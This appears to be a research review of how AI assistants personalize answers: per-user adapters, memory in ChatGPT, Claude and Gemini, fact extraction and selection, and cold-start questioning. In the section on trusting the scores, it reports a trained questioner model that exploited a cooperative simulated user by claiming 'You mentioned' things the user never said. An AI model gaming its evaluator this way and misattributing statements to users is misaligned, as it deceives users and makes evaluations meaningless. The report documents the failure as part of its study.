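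They then tested the writing itself by generating titles for researchers' abstracts and comparing them with the titles the researchers had written. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 points in accuracy produced almost equally good titles. Putting relevant examples of the researcher's past choices in the prompt worked better than any of these methods, by about 3 points of word overlap for a model with 7 billion weights. The same technique had done no better than chance in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, who blamed the limits of their older model of about the same size.

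A system can also write several drafts and send the best one. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured how closely the best draft matched what the user had written. The match kept improving as they added drafts, but generic reward models rarely picked the best one. The researchers conclude that the language model can already write in a way that suits the user and that the difficulty is choosing the best draft. Some of the improvement is due to chance, though, because each extra draft is another opportunity to share words with the user's text.

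Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training a small network, shared by all users, to pick drafts using the language model's internal representations of the question, the user's profile and the draft. The network has at most 30 million weights, but it chose better on all nine datasets than four generic reward models, the largest of which has 8 billion. It also did about as well as methods that need each user's labeled choices, in the one setting where they could construct such data (explaining recommendations to users). An 8-billion-weight reward model that they fine-tuned for each dataset did somewhat better than the network, but it too was shared by all users. A shared model that reads about the user may therefore provide much of what per-user training offers.

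### Adapters on the LaMP benchmark

LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models, tests whether a system can reproduce what a particular person wrote or chose, such as the tag they gave a film or the headline they put on an article. In 2024, researchers mainly tried two approaches to it. One retrieves relevant items from the user's history and adds them to the prompt. The other, called OPPU, trains an adapter for each user.

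In *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both with their own method, TAP-PER, on Llama 3.1 8B. TAP-PER stores a prefix of eight learned vectors for each user, which the system places before the request as if they were words. A shared network also reads the user's whole history and gives more weight to relevant and recent items. The table includes a useful baseline, a model trained on the task with everyone's data but given no information about the user.

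| Task | Shared task model | Best retrieval setting | Adapter per user | TAP-PER without user prefix | Full TAP-PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice (accuracy) | 64.2% | 65.9% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| News category (accuracy) | 78.9% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Movie tag (accuracy) | 59.5% | 59.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 75.1% |
| Product rating (average error) | 0.286 | 0.375 | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.170 |
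| News headline (word overlap) | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 21.9 |
| Paper title (word overlap) | 51.2 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

A per-user adapter did substantially better than the shared task model on movie tags and product ratings. It made little difference on citations, news categories and headlines, and did slightly worse on paper titles. Adding retrieved history and a written profile to the adapter raised accuracy on citations to 71.5% but lowered it on movie tags to 52.1%, so combining methods does not reliably improve results.

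TAP-PER did best on every task, and much of its gain did not require training on the individual user. Without the user's prefix, the shared network still beat the baseline on five of the six tasks by reading the user's history. The prefix helped most with movie tags, where it added 9.4 points. People probably use tags in their own consistent ways, which a system can learn only from their data. For product ratings, reading the history mattered more than the prefix.

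LaMP scores models on imitation, which differs from personal alignment. A journalist who asks an assistant for a headline may want a better one than their own, and the therapist doesn't want an answer about back pain in the therapist's own style. The gains in the two writing tasks are also small (1.7 and 2.6 points of overlap), and a user might not notice them.

### What it costs to store and run

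Cao and colleagues report that an OPPU adapter has about 4.2 million weights and a TAP-PER prefix about 32,000. These sizes allow a rough estimate of how much storage a provider needs. The estimates in the table use two bytes per weight and one byte per character of text.

| Stored for each user | Size | Total for 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction of 5,000 characters | 5 KB | 0.5 TB |
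| TAP-PER prefix | 66 KB | 6.6 TB |
| TAP-PER prefix and 1,000 history items | 8.3 MB | 830 TB |
| Adapter | 8.4 MB | 840 TB |
| Full copy of an 8-billion-weight model | 16 GB | 1,600,000 TB |

Keeping a full copy of the model for every user is impractical. Adapters are feasible to store, but each takes up over a thousand times as much space as a page of text. Cao and colleagues describe their prefix as 130 times smaller than an adapter, but that comparison covers only the trained weights. Their method also keeps a processed copy of the user's history, and with 1,000 items it needs almost the same space per user as an adapter. Adapters would probably be bigger for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

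A text profile takes more computing time per use, because the model has to read it again with every request. On the graphics processor (GPU) that Cao and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B took 108 milliseconds to read a 1,024-token prompt, then 29 milliseconds to write each token of the answer. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes almost nine seconds to write, so a 1,024-token profile would add only about 1% to the user's wait. Computing a TAP-PER prefix from 1,000 history items took one millisecond.

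For someone who sends ten requests a day, reading that profile takes about 6.6 minutes of GPU time a year. An adapter would therefore save computing time only if training it, and retraining it as the user's tastes changed, took less time than that. The threshold is probably lower, since a busy server reads many prompts at once. TAP-PER needs about half as much training time per user as OPPU, and the version without a user prefix needs no per-user training.

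Rezk and colleagues consider it infeasible at scale to train each user's assistant by reinforcement learning from a personal reward model, because the provider would have to manage an adapter for every user, deal with unstable training, and use orders of magnitude more computing power than it takes to steer a shared model. Choosing among drafts avoids the training but requires more computation for every answer. With 16 drafts, the system writes 16 times as much, and Ma and colleagues found that scoring the drafts with an 8-billion-weight reward model takes about as much computation as writing them. Their small network scores the drafts with almost no added computation, but the system still has to write them.

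Adapters also depend on the model they were trained with. When a provider releases a new model, it has to retrain every user's adapter, while a written profile can go straight into the new model's prompt.

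## How much do memory and user profiles improve answers?

A written profile helps only if it contains the right facts and the assistant uses them at the right moments. Suppose the physical therapist once asked an assistant to shorten a handout on back pain "for my patients". Months later, the therapist asks what helps with a stiff neck, and the assistant replies with doses and trial results, although the question doesn't mention the therapist's job. That reply depends on four steps:

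1. Extraction: a model infers from the old conversation that the user is a physical therapist.
2. Storage: the system saves this fact and revises it if it stops being true.
3. Selection: when the new question arrives, the system picks this fact and leaves out others, such as the user's love of jazz.
4. Use: the model changes the answer to suit a therapist.

If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time and the failures were unrelated, the therapist would get this reply 66% of the time. Memory can also make an answer worse than the default. If a novelist asks for help with a scene set in a clinic, the assistant might record that they are a therapist, and later answer a question about their own sore neck with advice meant for a clinician.

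### How ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved facts. ChatGPT added to the list during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and carried nothing else into later chats. A year later, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which also picks up facts that users mention in passing. The June 2026 redesign relies mainly on this process. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve it to free users to about a fifth of the previous level, which made it practical to offer them the new system.

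ChatGPT can also use standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches a user's history only when the history seems likely to help. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary that users can read and correct may leave out details that ChatGPT uses, and the list of sources under a reply may be incomplete. Users therefore can't always find out which stored fact led to a bad answer.

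Anthropic has changed how Claude stores memories. The older version, which some Enterprise customers still have, rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that the new version saves separate topics during the conversation, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next chat can take that into account. Users can read, edit or delete each topic. Each project has its own memory, so facts from one project stay out of another. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats when the user asks about them.

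By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. It would normally remember that a therapist treats back pain but not that a patient has it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a setting that lets users include such topics, though Claude never saves some information, including government ID numbers and criminal history.

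Google says Gemini checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with each request. In November 2026, Google began letting users see and edit a summary of what Gemini remembers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that the feature is officially for adult subscribers in the United States but also worked on a free account outside the country.

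OpenAI tested its new system against the previous year's. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives these results:

| What OpenAI tested | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts about the user | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following the user's preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Long-term accuracy | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These are large improvements, and the failure rate for factual recall fell by almost half. But OpenAI wrote test requests for which the right answer depends on something the user said earlier, such as a vegetarian asking for dinner ideas. The results therefore measure how well ChatGPT uses a memory when it needs one, not how often people's requests need one or whether users liked the answers better. The new system still failed to follow the user's preferences in more than a quarter of cases.

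### Inferring facts from conversations

Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested extraction, selection and use separately in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* to find out where memory fails. They used 550 conversations by 50 real users from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Three paid annotators judged the results of each step.

In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed lasting facts about real users and about simulated users from three existing benchmarks. Annotators then accepted, rejected or questioned each of 1,983 facts. They found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real, so tests on simulated users make this step look easier than it is.

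GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 facts that annotators had questioned or rejected by what was wrong with them. Of these, 54% were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that a user was learning French, based on one translation request. Another 20% weren't supported by the conversation, and 16% treated the content of a task as information about the user. For example, one person who asked for a cover letter for a fictional applicant was recorded as having the applicant's five years of marketing experience.

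The annotators often disagreed about which facts were sound. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They could judge only whether the conversation supported a fact, not whether it was true, so the user may really have been learning French.

Many of these errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful facts. It caught 93% of the problematic ones, but about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. When they sent the flagged facts back to the first model for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test with 250 facts. Part of the gain may come from more cautious wording. "Once asked for a French translation" is easier to accept than "is learning French", but it also gives the assistant less information about the user.

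### Choosing what to use

Few of the facts in a profile are relevant to a typical request. Zhang and colleagues paired facts about real users with 41 new requests and asked annotators and five language models whether each fact should affect the answer. The annotators selected about 20% of the facts, while the models selected 40–60%. The researchers had already removed user-request pairs with fewer than two potentially relevant facts, so the share of relevant facts is probably lower for ordinary requests.

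The most precise of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 84% of the facts that most annotators considered relevant, but only 37% of the facts it selected were relevant by that standard. Agreement was higher among the models (0.60) than among the annotators (0.43), and lowest between models and annotators (0.30). Checking one model's selections with other models would therefore do little to remove the irrelevant facts.

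In one such error, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, classified a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music, with the explanation that a creative person might like more examples. After the researchers trained it on the annotators' choices, it classified the trait as irrelevant. The training raised the share of its selections that were relevant from 27% to 61%, but lowered the share of relevant facts it found from 94% to 67%. Whether this is a good trade depends on which facts are involved, since missing a food allergy is much worse than needlessly mentioning a love of jazz.

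Errors in extraction and selection compound. If 58% of extracted facts are sound, 37% of selected facts are relevant, and the two are unrelated, roughly 21% of the facts that reach the final step are both sound and relevant. With the improved extraction and selection, the share would be about 55%. These numbers come from research systems, and a commercial product could do better or worse.

A common way to select memories is to look for ones that resemble the request. This can miss important facts, because "Where should I eat lunch?" has no words in common with "lives in Austin". Fisher, Neville and Park (2026), in *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization*, propose choosing memories by how much they would change the answer. Their method, RUMS, gives a set of memories S the score

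utility(S) = H(answer | request) − H(answer | request, S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what to write. If the model were equally likely to recommend any of 64 restaurants, the entropy would be log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If knowing the user's city cut the options to 8, the entropy would fall to 3 bits, so this memory would be worth 3 bits. If knowing the user's age cut the options only to 32, that memory would be worth 1 bit.

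To measure a model's uncertainty about its answer, RUMS has it write several sample answers and averages its uncertainty about each next token. If no set of memories reduces this average enough, RUMS uses none. The best set reduced it by an average of 0.50 for requests that invited personalization and 0.12 for trivia questions, so the reduction separates the two fairly well. Calculating the reduction for many sets of memories is slow, so the researchers trained a small model to predict it.

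For 60 requests, four annotators also chose from a list of 50 kinds of facts, such as location and age. The table compares their majority choices with those of three methods. "Relevant" is the share of a method's selections that the annotators also chose, and "found" is the share of the annotators' choices that the method selected.

| Method | Synthetic requests: relevant / found | Real requests: relevant / found |
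|---|---|---|
| RUMS, calculated directly | 61% / 70% | 48% / 36% |
| GPT-4 with a few examples | 53% / 65% | 42% / 39% |
| Similarity to the request | 9% / 23% | 17% / 27% |

RUMS clearly beats similarity, but its advantage over GPT-4 is small on real requests. Fisher and colleagues report a combined F1 score that favors RUMS more strongly on real requests (0.53 against 0.39). F1 normally lies between the two percentages, but 0.53 is higher than both, so they must have averaged it differently. There were only 30 real requests, so small differences mean little.

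The next test was whether better selection produces better answers, with GPT-4 as the main judge. The table below covers 100 real requests, half of which called for personalization. The results are for the small trained model that selects fewer memories. A positive number means RUMS won more comparisons than it lost.

| RUMS compared with | Answers by Llama 70B | Answers by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No memories | +0.05 | +0.20 |
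| All 50 memories | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Memories similar to the request | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Memories chosen by GPT-4 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

Answers were better with selected memories than with none, especially for GPT-4, but giving the model all 50 memories worked at least as well. RUMS's clearest advantage here is its lower cost. At the prices Fisher and colleagues assumed, sending all 50 memories with a million requests a day would cost about $165,000 a month, compared with $6,900 for the few that RUMS selects. They cite earlier research in which performance fell as the number of memories grew, so selection may matter more for someone with years of chats.

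Fisher and colleagues prove that less uncertainty means a more useful answer if certain assumptions hold, including that the model's probabilities match what the user wants. In their experiments, GPT-4 invented the user profiles, so every fact in them was true and current. RUMS cannot detect whether a fact is still true, so a memory that someone is in Singapore narrows the choice of restaurants just as much after they have flown home.

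### When memories go out of date

OpenAI explains its redesign of ChatGPT's memory with the example of a user who once planned a trip to Singapore and now asks for takeout that is still open. With the old system, ChatGPT suggests places that serve food in Singapore at five in the morning. The new system changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and then recommends restaurants near the user's home in California. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, the old saved memories often went stale, relied on users to update them, and could contradict each other.

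A trip is an easy case because it has an end date. A new job is harder, but the user will probably mention it eventually. Changes in taste are harder still, because people may not mention or even notice them. If the therapist starts teaching and now wants short explanations for students, the assistant may have to infer this from the therapist's requests.

A system that gives old and new evidence equal weight adapts slowly. If a user has asked for long answers 50 times and then begins to prefer short ones, a majority count won't switch until the 51st request for a short one. Forgetting everything after a month would also be a mistake, since general preferences can last for years, as Kirk and colleagues found. A sensible system would replace facts about the user's circumstances quickly and keep general preferences until it has good evidence of a change.

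Users can correct an outdated memory, but it may be stored in several places. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original source. Claude also keeps saved memories after the user deletes the chat they came from. As of March 2026, Google told Gemini users who wanted to remove a fact from a connected app to delete every chat that mentioned it and disconnect the app.

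There is little evidence about how well memory and user profiles work. The 75.1% figure for long-term accuracy comes from OpenAI itself, and Zhang and colleagues studied only facts that were unlikely to change within a conversation.

### Do people prefer the personalized answers?

In the last step, Zhang and colleagues gave five models only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each wrote a personalized answer, and the same three annotators compared it with a generic one without being told which was which. Taking each fact separately, they rated which answer they would prefer, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one).

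The average rating was 3.18, barely above the neutral point of 3. In 54.6% of cases, the annotators judged the personalized answer equal to or worse than the generic one. On average, personalization slightly improved answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made answers from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

This result is weak even though the test favored personalization. The annotators had already approved the facts, and the rating question drew their attention to each one. A product that has to extract and select the facts itself would presumably do worse.

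AI judges were more enthusiastic about the same answers:

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Even the best of these correlations is low, but so is the correlation between the annotators' own ratings, at 0.33. By a rough calculation, a fourth annotator who agreed with the others to the same extent would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average. The best AI judges are therefore not much worse than another person at predicting which answers people will like more. Their main fault is overstating the benefit of personalization, which is a serious problem for studies that rely on an AI judge to compare personalized answers with generic ones. Fisher and colleagues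 relied on one, though they also ran a small evaluation with people, which they say supported their results.

Some AI judges gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, such as one that begins "Given your interest in machine learning", even when the rest of the answer was the same. Human annotators hardly cared about the mention. Claude Sonnet 4.6 penalized it too much, rating such answers 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned facts more often in their own answers also tended to reward this more as judges, though with only five models the pattern is tentative.

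The annotators read other people's conversations and had to guess from a short list of facts what each user would want. The users themselves would have known whether those facts were true and whether they mattered that day. A user might have liked a personalized answer more than the annotators did because it met a need they couldn't see, or less because it relied on something false. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of the 50 users would have preferred the personalized answers. The study also averages the annotators' ratings, which could hide a benefit that only some people want.

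The study also doesn't measure how much effort memory saves. If the therapist would have typed "I'm a physical therapist" anyway, memory saves a few seconds and leaves the answer about the same.

### What people want, and what they got

How much people want personalization depends heavily on the request. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked each of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2025 whether they would want a chatbot to personalize its answers to 20 questions from a set of 60. For "What should I make for dinner tonight?", 66% said yes, as did 63% for a question about how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview, but only 21% did for two questions about Python code.

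Averaged across questions, people wanted personalization for 57% of travel questions, 41% of health questions and 30% of technology questions. They wanted it more for subjective questions (48%) than for objective ones (34%). People were answering hypothetically, and may not have thought of everything personalization could change. For example, someone who says no to personalized code might still want the assistant to remember which version of Python they use.

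In a separate field study at the same time, Wang and colleagues had 800 people turn on personalization, ask the same 13 questions from their own accounts, and send back the answers. Half used ChatGPT and half used Gemini. This is better evidence than a test with invented profiles, but it is now old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o mini, and the study took place more than a year before OpenAI's redesign.

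When participants asked ChatGPT to suggest five cuisines, it included both Italian and Mexican for 378 of the 387 people who got a usable answer. It suggested Ethiopian food to four people, Chinese to three and Vietnamese to one. People wanted more personalization for this question than for most others, yet nearly everyone got much the same list. Some may never have discussed food with ChatGPT, which would have left it with only the population default to use.

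Wang and colleagues also report that the chatbots personalized most other recommendations more than people wanted, but this finding is less convincing. They measured personalization as the average share of users who did not receive each of the five most common suggestions. If each of the top five movies went to 60% of users, the score would be 40%. But a chatbot can give different answers to the same question by chance, which would raise the score even if it had no information about the users. The cuisine result doesn't have this problem, because the cuisine recommendations varied so little.

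Tests that simulate users by putting their traits directly in the prompt may greatly overstate how much memory changes answers in practice. When the researchers added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for movies, ChatGPT's model recommended *Black Panther* every time, compared with 6% of the time for users described as White. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended the film to one of 400 people, half of whom were Black. A model reacts much more strongly to a fact in the request than to what it has picked up over months of ordinary use.

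Even when users had deliberately supplied information, ChatGPT didn't always use it. It told 39% of the people who had put their name in its standing instructions that it didn't know their name. When people hadn't supplied a name, ChatGPT gave one anyway in 24% of cases, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. One participant reported that nothing in ChatGPT's saved memories about them was true. This is only one person's report, but unlike the annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study, the participant could judge whether the memories were accurate.

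Most of the people Wang and colleagues asked had never checked what ChatGPT remembered, and 68% didn't know that it kept a list of memories. Among those whose list had something in it, 55% didn't know. After looking at their lists, 23% wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and 36% said they might, but 91% said they would keep using memory.

By the end of the study, only 26% of participants wanted to leave personalization on. The researchers think seeing it in action changed people's minds. But they had asked everyone to turn it on for the study, so some participants may have just wanted their old settings back.

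A better test would give memory to some randomly chosen users, withhold it from others, and see which group gets more done or is happier with the answers after several months. Alibaba did something similar when it removed personal data from its recommendations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports such an experiment in the announcement of its redesigned memory.

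## How quickly can an assistant learn what a new user wants?

An assistant faces a cold start when it has no relevant history for a user or a new kind of task. The German news site's algorithm had this problem on readers' first few visits, when the editors' choices did better than the algorithm's.

An assistant can face a cold start even with an established user. After a year of chats, it may have learned how a physical therapist likes medical answers but still have little evidence of how the therapist wants a wedding toast to sound. This will happen often if preferences are as specific to each question as Ahn and colleagues found in surveys.

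### Choosing what to ask

The simplest way to learn what a new user wants is to ask. Recommender researchers studied this approach long before chatbots, and in *Getting to Know You* (2002), Rashid, Albert and colleagues tested which films a site should ask new users to rate. They point out that a food recommender learns little by asking whether someone likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do, and a travel site learns little by asking about Burkina Faso, because most people have never been there. A question is useful only if the user can answer it and people's answers differ.

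To find films that divide opinion, the researchers used entropy, which is highest when a film's ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Entropy alone worked very poorly. Two people in a pilot study each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they could rate, partly because obscure films can have high entropy. For example, a film with only two ratings, one star and five stars, looks very divisive.

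Rashid and colleagues then ran a live test with 351 new users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that asked for ten ratings before recommending anything. The site showed ten films per page.

| Films the site showed | Average pages needed |
|---|---|
| The most popular | 1.9 |
| Ones the user had probably seen, judging by earlier ratings | 2.3 |
| A balance of popular and divisive | 4.0 |
| Mostly random (the site's old method) | 7.0 |

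These averages leave out the 49 people who gave up. Users who declined to join the experiment got the old method, so the last row is only a rough comparison.

Questions that are easy to answer can still be uninformative. In a simulation using old ratings, the method in the second row collected 57 ratings per user, but its predictions were about as inaccurate as those based on eight ratings of random films. Rashid and colleagues suspect that it asked Star Trek fans about one Star Trek film after another. An assistant that asked about greetings, sign-offs and exclamation marks would similarly learn a lot about one small part of a user's taste. Zemel and Boutilier (2003), in *An Active Approach to Collaborative Filtering*, proposed asking for whichever ratings would most improve the recommendations. Later methods for assistants share this idea.

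### How fast the error falls

Suppose an assistant is learning one of a user's preferences, such as how long an answer should be, from n observations. Each observation is the user's true preference plus noise with variance σ², so the average of the n observations has noise variance σ²/n. Preferences vary between users with variance τ².

The best estimate is the same kind of weighted average as in Castro and colleagues' model, with this weight on the population mean:

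u = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²) = k / (n + k), where k = σ²/τ²

The user's own data get the remaining weight, n/(n + k). Koren's adjustment for harsh and generous film raters has this form, with k = 10. Averaged over all users, the expected squared error is

u²τ² + (1 − u)²σ²/n = τ² × k/(n + k)

The population default has an error of τ², so k/(n + k) is the share of the default's error that remains. The table shows this share for k = 4, when the noise in one observation has four times the variance of people's preferences. The last column is for a system that uses only the user's average.

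| Observations | Weight on the user's data | Remaining error with shrinkage | Error with the user's average alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 400% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 16 | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 36 | 90% | 10% | 11% |

Without shrinkage, the system needs more than k observations to beat the default. This may be one reason why, in Rezk and colleagues' tests with about 15 comparisons per new person, several of the personalized reward models did worse than a pooled one.

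Shrinkage never does worse than the default on average, but it can do worse for people whose tastes are typical. After four observations at k = 4, a user who is d standard deviations from the mean has an expected error of 0.25d² + 0.25, in units of τ², compared with d² under the default. The default is better for anyone within 0.58 standard deviations of the mean, which is 44% of users if preferences follow a bell curve. These users lose little from shrinkage, and the assistant can't identify them in advance.

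Survey data from Ahn and colleagues show how much k can vary. When people answered the same question twice, 61.2% of the variance was stable and 38.8% was noise, so k is about 0.6 and a single answer removes 61% of the error. But only 6.4% of the variance came from a general tendency that carried over to other questions. An assistant learning that tendency from answers to different questions would have to treat the other 93.6% as noise, which makes k about 15. How quickly it learns therefore depends heavily on whether the next request resembles the earlier ones.

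### When models ask without special training

A language model can ask a new user questions before it answers. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested how well 21 models did this on ten sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning. A language model simulated the users. Each user had preferences about a few traits of the answer, such as jargon or analogies, and revealed only those the tested model asked about.

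Each model answered in three ways: with no information about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full list of preferences. An AI judge graded how well the answer matched each preference, and the researchers averaged the grades, giving more weight to the preferences that mattered more to the user. They then put the result on a scale from the generic answer to the fully informed one:

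score = 100 × (after asking − generic) / (fully informed − generic)

If the generic answer earns a grade of 3, the fully informed one 4.5, and the one written after asking 3.3, the score is 20. If asking lowers the grade to 2.7, the score is −20.

The score was negative in 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, or 29%. Scores ranged from −50 to 40. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went badly could be higher or lower than 29%, although Li and colleagues describe the figure as a share of attempts at personalization. They think the models often changed parts of the answer that were already fine.

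The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions, asking more helped on social reasoning and hurt on mathematics and science. Personalizing also lowered accuracy, from 65.2% of problems right without it to 61.8% when models had the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two thirds of the loss came from adapting to preferences and would have occurred even if the questions had revealed every preference.

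The models, which include GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so the 29% is a poor guide to how often the assistants of late 2026 fail. It still shows that letting a capable model ask questions doesn't guarantee a better answer.

### Learning several preferences from one answer

The shrinkage formula handles one preference at a time. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use correlations between preferences to learn about several at once. They begin with a physical therapist and a patient who ask the same question about back pain without saying what kind of answer would help.

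Their method, CAPE, has two stages. In the first, developers collect complete preference profiles from many users and fit a model of which preferences go together. In the second, the system asks a new user up to five questions, each about one criterion, such as humor or formal definitions. The user answers on a scale from 1 to 5 or says they have no strong preference. After each answer, the system updates its predictions for all the other criteria. It then passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

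One version of CAPE assumes that users fall into types, which makes the calculation easy to follow. Suppose half of users are casual and half are formal. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of casual users and 20% of formal ones, and humor appeals to 70% and 10%. At first, the system gives a new user a 40% chance of wanting humor. If the user asks for a conversational tone, Bayes' rule raises the probability that they are casual to

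0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

The chance that they want humor then rises to 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 10% ≈ 59%, although nobody asked about it.

The same numbers can be used to choose the first question. Information gain is the expected fall in the system's uncertainty about the user's type, which starts at 1 bit. A question about tone reduces this uncertainty by 0.40 bits on average and one about humor by 0.30, so tone is the better first question. A question that both types would answer the same way, like the one about vanilla ice cream, has zero information gain.

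The version that produced the main results uses linear regression instead of types. It predicts the user's preference on each criterion based on which other criteria the system has asked about and how the user answered. It has about 12,000 weights in total, compared with 8 billion in the language models that Bose and colleagues trained or prompted to ask questions. On three of the four problem sets, it chose questions using a simpler rule than information gain, asking about criteria whose answers were hard to predict.

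Bose and colleagues tested the methods on four of the PrefDisco problem sets. As before, a generic answer scores 0 and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences scores 100.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| Same model, trained by reinforcement learning to ask | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
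| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| CAPE, five questions | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

Bose and colleagues emphasize the comparison with reinforcement learning, which averages 68.5 to CAPE's 80.8. The population average is a stronger baseline, scoring 75.5 with no questions to the user. A developer could therefore get about 93% of CAPE's improvement over a generic answer by learning what people usually want from this kind of task and telling the model. CAPE's five questions add about five points, closing about a fifth of the remaining gap.

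This is a strong argument for fixing the default first. Whether a gain of about one point per question is worth a user's time depends on how burdensome the questions are to answer.

The choice of questions mattered very little. When the system picked them at random, the answers' average grade was only 0.01 points lower on a five-point scale, less than the usual variation between runs. Choosing them well saved about one question in six. Using the correlations mattered much more, since without them the questions barely improved on the population average. The typical simulated user cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria the system could ask about. If a user cares about three, five random questions will find one of them on average, so the system has to infer the others.

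The reinforcement learning results show what can go wrong without a model of these correlations. With 20 criteria, five questions can be chosen and ordered in almost 1.9 million ways, and the model receives only a single score at the end of training conversations, which doesn't show which questions helped. In one medical example, the trained model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, which covered something that mattered to only one of them. CAPE's first stage avoids this problem because every entry in a complete profile shows directly what a user wants.

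### How far to trust these scores

A model trained against simulated users can also learn to exploit them. Bose and colleagues trained another questioner with a more cooperative simulated user, and it began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. The simulated user accepted this, but a real user would probably have objected.

The simulated users in the main test also know exactly what they want and never contradict themselves. In the retest described earlier, real people chose the same AI response again only 68% of the time. Noisier answers would make each question less informative, so CAPE's five-point advantage might shrink. Noise would affect the population average less, because it tends to cancel out across many people.

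A language model partly invented the preferences by deciding which criteria were relevant to each user and problem. When three people checked a sample of these decisions, their majority agreed with 61.5% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 then both wrote and graded the answers in the CAPE test. A test of real preferences would need users to judge answers written for them, as people did in Kirk and colleagues' study.

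Bose and colleagues also removed any criterion that appeared in at least 10% of problems, to concentrate on task-specific preferences, and any that fewer than three users cared about. But preferences that come up in many tasks are the kind an assistant should ask about once and remember. Asking about them could be worth more than it was in this test if people disagree about them, while the default would do even better if people mostly agree.

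CAPE needs complete profiles before it can help anyone. A simulator can produce these easily, but real people would have to state their preferences on every criterion for many kinds of task.

### Starting from a language model's guess

A developer with no data about other users could ask a language model what people tend to want. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tested this on choices by real people, mostly in surveys about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. The language model, Qwen3-32B, estimates trade-offs in familiar units. For example, it might estimate that a Swiss commuter would pay 30 francs to save an hour, so each extra minute of travel is as bad as adding half a franc to the fare. The system starts from these estimates and updates them with Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

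The table shows how often each method predicted people's choices before seeing any choice by that person.

| Choice | No prior knowledge | Model's guess about people in general | Model's guess from facts about the user | Fitted to other people's choices and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rail or car | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London transport | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
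| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or gasoline car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

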